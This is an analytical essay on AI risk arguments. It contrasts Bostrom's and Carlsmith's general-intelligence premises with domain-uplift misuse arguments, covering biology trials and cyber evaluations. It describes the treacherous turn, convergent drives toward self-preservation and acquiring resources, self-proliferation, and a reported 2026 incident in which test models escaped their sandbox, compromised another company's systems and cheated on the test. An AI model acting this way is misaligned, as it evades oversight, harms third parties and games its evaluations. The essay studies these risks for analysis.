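# Autonomous cyberattacks and the return of general competence to AI misuse arguments

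## From general intelligence to specific dangerous capabilities

An autonomous cyberattack is an intrusion into a computer network that an AI system carries out largely by itself, with no person choosing the individual steps. People who worry about such attacks usually class them as misuse of AI, along with the possibility that a chatbot might coach a terrorist through making a pathogen. The misuse argument about pathogens rests on the fairly modest assumption that someone could get specialised knowledge they lacked from a model (the trained program at the core of an AI system, which takes in text or other data and produces more of it). It doesn't require believing that machines will ever match people's general competence.

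An older and much bolder argument than the one about misuse starts from the belief that AI will acquire broad cognitive ability at or above the human level. It holds that systems with that much ability and the wrong aims could take control from humans. The two arguments seemed easy to separate while AI only answered questions. A program that breaks into a network unaided is harder to assign to one or the other, because it needs general abilities such as planning, detecting failures and coping with unfamiliar machines.

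### The general-intelligence argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the bolder argument its best-known form, first in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and then in *Superintelligence* (2014). Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote a more cautious version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Their shared ground comes down to five premises:

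- G1: AI systems will have broad ability, and it makes sense to rank that ability on something like one scale.
- G2: Some systems will pass the human level.
- G3: These systems will pursue goals themselves.
- G4: Some of those goals will conflict with ours.
- G5: The systems will improve their own abilities, and so pull further ahead.

Neither man sets out exactly these five. The list is a composite, and they lean on its parts very differently.

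Bostrom starts with a graph that has intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. By intelligence he roughly means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and final goals are the things an agent wants for their own sake. Every possible artificial mind is a point on the graph. G1 comes from the intelligence axis, though Bostrom hedges it a little by allowing that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational in every domain. G2 comes from his 2014 book, where he defined a superintelligence as a mind that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest", a phrase Carlsmith quotes.

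Part of the case that this is possible is physical. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern computer runs at around two billion cycles a second. A brain also has to fit inside a skull, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Carlsmith takes these comparisons from Bostrom's book. They make it hard to believe that the human brain is at the upper limit of what is possible, though they don't show that a faster machine would plan better than a person.

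Bostrom relies on two theses for G3 and G4. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about calculating the digits of pi. The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not mean designers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they like. The argument needs the thesis because without it one could hope that a clever enough machine would work out how to be good. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that philosophers in the Kantian tradition have hoped for something close to that, since they hold that greater rationality brings a better grasp of morality.

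The second thesis, instrumental convergence, connects odd goals to conflict with humans. An agent is more likely to achieve its final goal, whatever that is, if it keeps running, keeps its present goals, reasons better, and has better technology and more resources. So agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, some of which conflict with human interests. Giving an agent a modest final goal does not obviously prevent this. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can always use more resources to check that there really are 32, as long as it has no better use for those resources. In the book, Bostrom adds that a system that expects people to resist its plan may hide the plan until it is strong enough to win. He calls this the treacherous turn.

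In 2012 Bostrom listed cognitive enhancement (G5) among the convergent goals but qualified it heavily, because an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. He gave it very high value only in special cases, such as when an agent is in a position to become the first superintelligence. By 2014 self-improvement had become central to his work, with a "seed" AI setting off an intelligence explosion. The main thesis in Gregor Betz's argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017) is that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of a superintelligence explosion. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a hostile reading of *Superintelligence*, bears on G1 because it argues that an explosion would require ability only in the domains that concern improving intelligence, rather than in virtually every domain.

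### Where Carlsmith needs less

Carlsmith's argument has six steps, all of which would happen by 2070. It becomes possible and affordable to build a certain kind of powerful AI system, and there are strong incentives to do so. Building such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. Some deployed systems then seek power in these ways, causing more than a trillion dollars of damage. The power-seeking grows until roughly all of humanity has permanently lost control, and that loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the probability of all six steps at about 5% in April 2021, a figure he called "highly-unstable", and raised it to more than 10% a year later.

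The systems in the first step have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. They also have what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, meaning that their model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, counts as a planner on his definition but lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board.

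Carlsmith's condition requires considerably less than G1 to G5. It narrows G2 from virtually all domains to a handful, and Carlsmith explicitly says that it does not require "human-level AI", superintelligence or AGI (artificial general intelligence, a term with several competing definitions). His examples of power-granting tasks are scientific research, engineering, business, military and political strategy, persuasion, and hacking. Hacking, the ability at issue in a cyberattack, is therefore one of the abilities that could make a system dangerous on his account.

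Carlsmith's argument barely relies on G1. He uses "intelligence" as a loose name for a cluster of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, and says readers who dislike the word can substitute the cluster. He grants that the cluster has many dimensions but does not think this rules out comparison, since a mansion can be preferable to a shack even though houses also differ in many ways. He puts less weight than others on G5's recursive self-improvement (a system making itself better at making itself better), and he does not assume that the systems he describes can modify themselves at all.

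He keeps G3 and G4 and spells them out more fully than Bostrom does. The systems he considers must plan, and their objectives must lead them to seek power that nobody meant them to have. He admits that his lower bar on ability includes some systems that might not be very threatening, on their own or even in aggregate.

### Why critics reject G1 and G2

Much of the criticism of G1 is about the word "intelligence". Wilks (2019), an AI researcher speaking at Gresham College in London, observed that Bostrom has to include "many domains" in his definition because computers have long beaten people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. Without that phrase, a pocket calculator could meet the definition. The definition therefore depends mostly on breadth, and Wilks notes that Bostrom himself concedes it is vague.

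The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a more technical objection, which Häggström (2021) describes and then answers in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Müller and Cannon reduce the argument to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. In the first premise, they say, "intelligence" means general intelligence, the full range of human cognitive abilities or better, while in the second it means only instrumental intelligence, skill at achieving whatever goal one has. They argue that a system with general intelligence could also reflect on its goals and see that some are monstrous, so the two premises cannot be combined.

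Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can reason about ethics as well as anyone, but it will judge any change to its goal by how many paperclips would result. He leaves some questions open in case there are objective moral facts. The reply seems right, but it depends on treating intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and it doesn't settle how broad that ability has to be.

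The familiar objection to G2 is that nothing grows without limit, including intelligence. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) gives the obvious answer, that a system need only be far more capable than humans to be dangerous, not infinitely capable. A better objection questions the link between intelligence and power, and Carlsmith, who is not a sceptic, states it well. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled their fate, so greater intelligence alone may not explain why humans control the fate of chimpanzees. A single human with no education or tools would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. If culture and technology account for much of human dominance, a high score on G1's scale may give a system less power than Bostrom supposes.

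### Naming the capability instead

One can think AI dangerous without settling any of this. The same survey notes that a limited AI, or one that is not general, can still do destructive harm. That idea was old, but it became a working method when researchers began naming specific capabilities a model might have and testing for them. The usual marker for this change is *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper by 21 researchers from AI companies, universities and research institutes. The paper asked what a developer or regulator would need to know about a new model before deciding whether to train it further or release it. It used "extreme" to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable disruption to society.

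"Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" proposed testing whether a model has certain dangerous capabilities and whether it has a propensity to use them harmfully. It listed nine such capabilities: cyber-offense, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is under test) and self-proliferation (its ability to escape and keep itself running elsewhere). Before the wider release of GPT-4 and Claude, a team called ARC Evals had already tested whether either model could self-proliferate.

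The paper also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that its own aims are bad. This neatly avoids G3 and G4 by assuming the bad intention, whether it is a person's or the model's. The remaining question is about ability, which an evaluator can try to answer in a laboratory.

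Shevlane and colleagues give a practical reason for focusing on specific dangerous capabilities, which is that developers of general-purpose models keep finding harmful abilities that nobody set out to create and need a way to detect them. They do not say that they wanted to avoid arguing about general intelligence. Nor did they avoid the older argument, since they cite Carlsmith on human disempowerment and list the ability to build new AI systems, which G5 requires. Carlsmith's remark that very little rests on the word "intelligence" comes closest to expressing such a motive, but he was clarifying an argument about misaligned systems, not misuse. The motive is therefore an inference, although the shift does let an evaluator test whether a model can break into a server without taking a position on G1.

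Three years on, this way of thinking is common in policy writing. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". He argues that models become more dangerous unevenly as they become more intelligent. In his account, cyber capability has advanced faster because a cyber operation happens entirely online and because training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding. Pathogens still take materials and laboratory work to make, and nuclear weapons fissile material.

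Long-horizon planning fits the method less well than the other entries in the 2023 table because it is much broader than a specific capability. Shevlane and colleagues describe it as making plans with many interdependent steps, "within and across many domains", adapting them to unexpected obstacles or adversaries, and carrying the skill over to novel settings. Their cyber-offense entry covers finding and exploiting software weaknesses, as well as making effective decisions once inside a network and evading defenders while pursuing an objective. They note that the riskiest scenarios combine several capabilities, and that a user or another AI system can sometimes supply a missing one. They do not say how much of long-horizon planning the cyber-offense entry already includes.

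### The security terms, and the question

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. In OpenAI's preliminary account, as CSIS relates it, the models took advantage of a previously unknown vulnerability, or weakness in software. A working method of taking advantage of a vulnerability is called an exploit. The models then escalated their privileges (gained rights on the system that they were not supposed to have), moved on to other systems, and collected information that helped them cheat on the test. This sequence is an intrusion, which means gaining unauthorised access to a network and extending it to reach an objective.

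A model cannot do this by itself, because it only produces output. It has to run as an agent, in a loop with tools, so that it can issue a command, see the result and issue another. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called the scaffold. "Agent" in this engineering sense describes how someone has set a model up. Bostrom and Carlsmith use the word for something that has its own goals and makes plans to achieve them. A system can be an agent in the first sense while people still dispute whether it is one in the second.

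Evaluators mostly measure hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) and cyber ranges. In a CTF, the solver has to retrieve a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable program or server, so evaluators can test one skill in isolation. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines, where evaluators can also test whether an AI system can carry out a whole chain of attack steps and recover when one goes wrong.

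A system that completes such a chain may not have the general ability that Bostrom had in mind. People have often argued that because humans use some ability to do a task, an AI that does the task will need that ability too. Carlsmith's impression is that these arguments have quite a poor track record.

Arguments about AI systems that carry out intrusions by themselves may bring back the premises about general ability that the misuse argument did not rely on. If they do, it matters which of G1 to G5 return, in how strong a form, and whether the evidence to the end of 2026 supports them.

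## The domain-uplift argument and what it assumes

The misuse argument about pathogens is the standard case of a domain-uplift argument, meaning an argument that AI is dangerous because it gives human attackers specialised knowledge or skill in one field. Written out in full, it comes to four premises and a conclusion:

- U1: Some people want to cause mass harm.
- U2: They lack specialised knowledge that they would need.
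- U3: A model supplies that knowledge.
- U4: They can do the rest themselves.
- U5: So more attacks succeed.

Because of U2, the argument is mostly about amateurs and small groups. A state weapons programme already employs people who know the biology, so it has less to learn from a model, though a model might still speed up its work. In his guide for CSIS, Musheno compares an actor's resources to a ladder, with rungs such as expertise, money, materials and access. Actors start with some rungs and AI can add others, but the harm becomes feasible only when the ladder is tall enough. U4 covers every rung that the model doesn't supply.

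### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is the increase in an actor's chance of causing a given harm when the actor adds AI to the tools already available:

Uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success with existing tools)

Both probabilities are for the same actor attempting the same harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group of amateurs with textbooks and a search engine has a 20% chance of working out a correct method for making a pathogen, and a 5% chance of managing everything else if it does. Its chance of success is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%. If a model raises the chance of finding a correct method to 80%, the chance of success becomes 0.80 × 0.05, or 4%, an uplift of three percentage points.

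Even a perfect source of knowledge could only get this group to 5%. If a second group has trained laboratory staff with a 50% chance of managing everything else, the same model raises its chance of success from 10% to 40%, an uplift of thirty points. The model makes success four times as likely for both groups, but the uplift in percentage points is ten times larger for the group that could already do more for itself.

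The baseline matters just as much. If a free model already gives the amateurs a 70% chance of finding a correct method, a new model that raises this to 80% adds only half a percentage point to their chance of success.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) builds a framework around this kind of comparison for open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. It defines marginal risk as the extent to which these models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology such as web search already make possible. Marginal risk is broader than uplift because it includes how defenders respond.

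The framework has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, estimates how large the risk already is without open models, and assesses how well existing defences protect against it. The analyst then looks for evidence that the models add to the risk, considers how easily defenders could deal with the new risk, and states what the analysis assumes. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse against these steps, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and found six of them incomplete. They concluded only that these six studies didn't by themselves show any extra risk, not that the studies were wrong.

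On biology, they gave reasons to doubt U2. A language model can produce accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but anyone can find it on the internet. They cited two 2024 studies, by Mouton and colleagues and Patwardhan and colleagues, which found that, compared with the internet, language models did not significantly increase access to the information a biological attack requires. They also suspected that information was not the main barrier.

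The models in those studies are now old, so the findings are weak evidence about current ones. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models against such baselines.

### Knowing that and knowing how

If information is not the main barrier, a lack of tacit knowledge may be. People gain tacit knowledge through practice and can't fully put it into words, such as how to tell from the look of a cell culture that something is going wrong. A model can write down a correct procedure without giving the reader this knowledge.

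Philosophers have argued over a closely related distinction for decades. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle attacked what he called the "intellectualist legend", the view that knowing how to do something is just knowing that certain things are true. One of his arguments was that this view leads to a regress. If doing anything intelligently required first considering a proposition intelligently, that act of considering would require an earlier one, and so on, so nobody could ever begin to act.

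His other arguments bear more directly on U4. He pointed out that telling a stupid player any set of truths would not immediately make him clever. He also thought that knowing how comes in degrees, while knowing a fact does not. "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated", he wrote, and inculcation takes time.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the opposite view in 2001. They hold that a person who knows how to swim knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for her to swim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* illustrates the obvious objection with an example. An instructor points to a swimmer and tells a beginner that this is a way he could swim too. The beginner correctly believes this, but he would still drown if thrown in. Stanley and Williamson reply that he knows the relevant fact, but to know how to swim he would have to grasp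 it under what they call a practical mode of presentation.

Critics complain that this phrase reintroduces know-how under another name. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that it doesn't solve the problem. Carlotta Pavese makes the most concrete attempt to explain it, using the analogy of a computer program. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her account, someone who represents a task practically has broken it down into parts they can already carry out.

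For U4, it doesn't matter much who is right, because both sides agree that the beginner can't swim. On either view, a true and complete set of instructions may not be enough. Pavese's version also helps explain why the same protocol can be useful to one reader and useless to another. A trained biologist can follow an instruction to move cells to a fresh dish because she can already do each part. A novice needs someone to break the instruction down further, and he may only be able to learn some parts by trying and failing a few times.

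AI could still help people acquire tacit knowledge. If procedures need practice and correction, a person who photographs a failing culture and gets an accurate diagnosis from a model is receiving something closer to coaching than to a textbook. How much this helps is an empirical question.

### The wet-lab trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested it with 153 novices over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind chatbots) and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Both groups had access to a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions.

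The novices received safety training and a short course in using LLMs, but no instruction in the biology or the equipment. They had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The LLM group could use the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

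The work followed the outline of viral reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA into rings called plasmids, and using plasmids to make cells produce a virus. There was also a pipetting task at the start and a separate task measuring RNA.

The primary outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the LLM group did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The observed uplift was about minus 1.4 percentage points, but the number of completions differed by only one, and the difference is far from statistically significant.

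This does not prove that the models were no help. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few people finished that, by their own calculation, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

There were also signs that the LLM helped with parts of the work. In the LLM group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The LLM group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

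To get more out of the data, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the fact. They estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.42 times as likely with an LLM, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and even a lower chance of success with an LLM, but a very large effect looks unlikely. For the three core tasks together, the estimated ratio was 1.32. Applied to the internet group's 6.6%, this would be an uplift of about two percentage points.

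Results on written tasks had looked more alarming. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Tacit knowledge may explain part, though not necessarily all, of the gap between writing a protocol and carrying it out. Hong and colleagues found some support for this, since both groups in their study rated YouTube more helpful than any single LLM, and watching someone work may convey sterile technique better than text does.

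But growing cells was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, and more than half of the people without an LLM managed it. Participants did much worse at assembling DNA. The problem there was partly with U3, and not only with manual skill, because the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong reagents, and novices were poorly placed to notice.

The trial also made U4 easier than it would be for an attacker, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to join the tasks into one continuous process. But they used models from mid-2025, and they warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Better models, more practised users or tools that automate laboratory work could raise the figure.

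### The competence that the human brings

U1 to U4 use very little of the general-intelligence argument. A person supplies the malice, so G3 and G4 are unnecessary, and no model has to improve itself, so G5 is too. In place of G1 and G2, the argument needs only a model that contains more knowledge of one subject than a particular amateur has, and a good textbook can meet that condition. Kapoor and colleagues could mention AI takeover in a footnote, call the scenarios speculative and leave them out without weakening their analysis of misuse.

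Yet making a pathogen takes plenty of general competence. Somebody has to put weeks or months of work in a sensible order, notice that a step has failed, find out why, and adjust when the equipment doesn't match the instructions. The domain-uplift argument assumes, in U4, that the human does all of this.

The wet-lab trial shows the division of labour. The novices decided which tasks to work on and when to abandon an attempt and start again, and they could try as often as they liked. The LLM users sent an average of 23 prompts a day and had to judge the responses and act on them. Ryle would have counted much of this as part of the skill itself, since he thought a skilled performer must be ready to catch and correct lapses as well as get a step right.

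The formula for uplift makes this easy to overlook. Both probabilities are for the same person, so one can calculate the difference without explaining where that person's ability to plan or recover comes from. In the invented example, that ability was simply included in the 5%.

Every domain-uplift argument of this kind assumes a human attacker who is already generally intelligent, so it does not require general intelligence in machines. This is not a flaw if the claim is only about people who use chatbots, since malicious people who can plan do exist. But it means that a safeguard aimed at knowledge, such as removing dangerous facts from a model, helps only while knowledge is what the attacker lacks.

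The line between U3 and U4 can also move. A model supplies knowledge when it explains how to grow cells, but it takes over a little of the work of recovering from failures when it works out why yesterday's culture died, and some of the planning when it plans the next two weeks. As the model takes over more of this work, the human has less to do and the argument depends on stronger assumptions about the model.

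### The same argument in cybersecurity

Early assessments of AI and hacking had much the same structure. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues used automated vulnerability detection as one of their examples and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. Attackers had long had access to fuzzers (programs that feed software unexpected inputs to make it fail) and free toolkits such as Metasploit, and there was no evidence that malicious users had automated this work with open models. Kapoor and colleagues stated that their judgment assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

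AI companies adopted similar comparisons in their safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has compared the thresholds at which its members consider further assessment or safeguards necessary. Amazon's threshold applies to a model that gives material uplift, beyond other public tools, to someone with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive hacking. Microsoft's "high" level involves meaningful uplift to an actor of low to medium skill. One way to test for uplift is a controlled trial in which some people have AI and others have only existing tools such as search engines. Hong and colleagues used this design in the laboratory.

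The Forum describes the cyber thresholds as parallel to those in other fields. They closely resemble the biology thresholds, even including an unskilled attacker, though the Forum doesn't claim that anyone copied them. It also identifies a separate threshold for systems that carry out whole attacks without human intervention, and U4 no longer describes those attacks.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) make a similar separation in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, listing "capability uplift" apart from the new risks of autonomous systems. Their main concern is that AI might greatly reduce the time and expertise needed to find vulnerabilities and develop exploits, which traditionally only skilled, well-funded attackers could do. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of their 50 new challenges, but none of the 12 hardest.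 They concluded that it could neither carry out a whole attack nor give significant help with a high-impact one. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face shows that such conclusions can quickly become outdated.

Their list of costs includes labour as well as knowledge. This changes the argument, because a model can save an expert forty hours by writing her exploit without teaching her anything. In biology, someone still has to carry out written instructions by hand, whereas in hacking a correct command works as soon as a person or a program runs it. Help with a task can therefore turn into doing the task more easily in hacking than in biology.

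Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, objected to how researchers were using capability scores. They argued that assessing a risk requires identifying a hazard and estimating how often it will occur and how bad the consequences would be. A capability test covers the hazard and only part of the frequency. It leaves out whether attackers would choose to use the model, which depends on things like cost, ease of use and whether the model helps them get past defences.

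Their best example is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, even though LLMs write fluent emails cheaply. Another group that tracks phishing saw a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a free service for registering domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda take this as a sign that writing the emails was probably not what held phishers back, though they allow that adoption may just have been slow.

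They also tested models on 100 neutrally worded technical questions of the sort an attacker might ask an assistant during an attack. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with at least 90% of them, though they had complied with between 8% and 34% of a set of openly malicious requests. Between 33% and 55% of the models' answers to the neutral questions were correct.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, although those scores look worrying on their own. They reasoned that this kind of help sped up techniques attackers already knew and was of limited use to anyone without technical knowledge. A complete novice still could not carry out an attack from start to finish. They considered the reply that capability tests are valuable as an early warning, since nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become threats. They accepted that their framework probably missed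 important factors, but thought researchers with limited time still had to set priorities.

Their point about method holds up better than their rating, which was for models that companies have long since replaced. The rating also depended on how much the human still had to do. They assessed chat assistants at a time when building an agent often required a custom scaffold and, in their words, "immense skill". They expected that attackers might adopt agents more widely if agents became easier to build.

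## What general agentic competence is

In the domain-uplift argument, a human attacker does the planning and troubleshooting. General agentic competence is the ability to do that work across many kinds of task. It consists of planning over many steps, recovering from errors, and adapting to unfamiliar environments. A system that can do all three in only one field has agentic competence, but that competence isn't general.

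General agentic competence is different from independence, expert knowledge and general intelligence, and machines often have some of these without the others. They are easy to confuse because capable people tend to have all four.

### Planning, recovery and adaptation

Engineers who design software agents already keep the parts separate. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that would defend the computers on a military vehicle against enemy malware. It defines a plan as a sequence or branching graph of actions that should turn the current state of the environment into one the agent prefers. The agent usually doesn't know the current state fully or accurately, so it has to infer some of it. A plan can also include decisions that depend on what the agent finds along the way.

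Their design has separate functions for monitoring an action, monitoring its effects, and adjusting when something goes wrong. Together, these functions let a system recover from failures, which matters more as a task gets longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task has 30 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of success. If any failure ends the attempt, the chance of finishing is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. If the system can repair four out of five failures, each step in effect succeeds 99% of the time, and the chance of finishing rises to about 74%, even though the system is no better at any step on the first try.

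Adaptation means coping with an environment that the system was not designed or trained for. Kott and colleagues require their agent to keep learning because enemy malware changes quickly. There is no sharp line between recovery and adaptation. Working out how an unknown login system behaves and then finding another way in takes far more ability than trying a second password after the first one fails.

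### Measuring breadth

The word "general" is harder to pin down. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared many definitions of intelligence and condensed what they had in common into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ

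Here π is the agent. An environment is anything that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards according to rules a computer could in principle follow. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight in the score, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The score Υ is the weighted sum of the agent's expected reward across all environments, with simple environments counting for far more than complicated ones.

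The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports considering performance across many environments but rejects this reason for the weighting. The definition is also difficult to turn into a usable test because no program can compute K in general, as Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

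The formula can still rank some simple cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is a single, fairly complicated environment and Deep Blue can do nothing else. It ranks below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. Legg and Hutter point out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable opponent if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

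A system that is good only at digital tasks loses nothing under the formula for lacking a body, because actions and observations are only symbols. But an office network takes a very long program to describe, so even perfect performance on it adds almost nothing to the score. The system could rank high or low depending on how it did in countless simpler environments that have nothing to do with computers. The formula also doesn't set a human level. Legg and Hutter thought people might not score very well, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses.

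The formula therefore describes breadth well in the abstract, but it is a poor guide to the breadth a particular kind of work requires. General agentic competence requires a much smaller set of environments, made up of tasks people actually do.

### Skill that training can buy

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that performance can mislead even when a test covers many tasks. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can make a system as skilled as they like at a given task, which hides how poorly it copes with anything else. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given how much it knew at the start and how much experience it needed.

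His explanation of why people misjudge machines is persuasive. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and the ability they used to learn it would have helped them learn other things. We can therefore safely infer general intelligence from their chess. That inference fails for a chess program if its skill came from its programmers' intelligence. The same is true of hacking, where a person who can break into an unfamiliar network is probably good at solving other technical problems, but a machine that can do so may not be.

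Chollet distinguishes several degrees of generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possibility doesn't generalise at all, because nothing about the game is uncertain. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a known task, such as telling cats from dogs in pictures the system hasn't seen. Broad generalisation covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations the developers could not have foreseen. His examples include a car that can drive itself anywhere. Extreme generalisation covers new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. By "generality" he means extreme generalisation over the range of things humans do.

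A system that is good only at digital tasks would fall short of generality in this sense. Whether it showed more than broad generalisation would depend on whether digital tasks count as one domain or several. If they count as several, a system that can do all of them has begun to transfer its competence between domains, rather than just being flexible within one. Counting them as several seems better. Debugging a program, reconciling a company's accounts and breaking into a server all happen on a computer, but they require different knowledge and go wrong in different ways.

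Two papers object to Chollet's definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. Chollet also proposed a set of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), as a test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so closely to one kind of puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles.

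The definition of general agentic competence keeps Chollet's emphasis on novel tasks but drops his emphasis on efficient learning. A model that needed most of the public internet as training data may be a very inefficient learner, but it is still competent in this sense if it can carry out tasks nobody prepared it for. Efficiency is left out because how an intruder learned makes no difference to the victim. Chollet's distinction between skill and learning efficiency matters more for forecasting, since skill that developers produced by training on similar cases may disappear when the cases change.

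### Breadth, depth and autonomy

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) distinguish performance from generality in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. Talk of "human-level AI" usually combines the two. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. "Competent" means at least as good as the median adult who has the relevant skill, and "expert" means at or above the 90th percentile of such adults. A competent AGI would reach the median on most cognitive tasks.

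In the framework, autonomy is a separate choice made when deploying a system, and a system could qualify as AGI before anyone deployed it. Physical skills would make the system more general but aren't required. The system needs metacognitive abilities, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for help. These abilities overlap with adaptation and recovery.

A system that works only through a computer could therefore be an AGI in their sense if it did well enough at most cognitive tasks. One that was good only at software and networks would be narrow, even if it outperformed every professional in those fields.

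Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that the labels "narrow" and "general" are too coarse because generality comes in degrees. They propose six levels, from no ability through mastery of a single task to the full range of human cognitive work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that these levels depend on the number and variety of tasks an agent masters, while Morris and colleagues grade systems by a minimum level of performance.

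Generality is one of four dimensions in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is how much an agent can affect its surroundings, and it depends on both the agent's powers and the kind of environment it acts in. Goal complexity rises as an agent becomes able to break a goal into many subgoals and to balance and sequence them. They rated four systems from 0 to 5 on each dimension:

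| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

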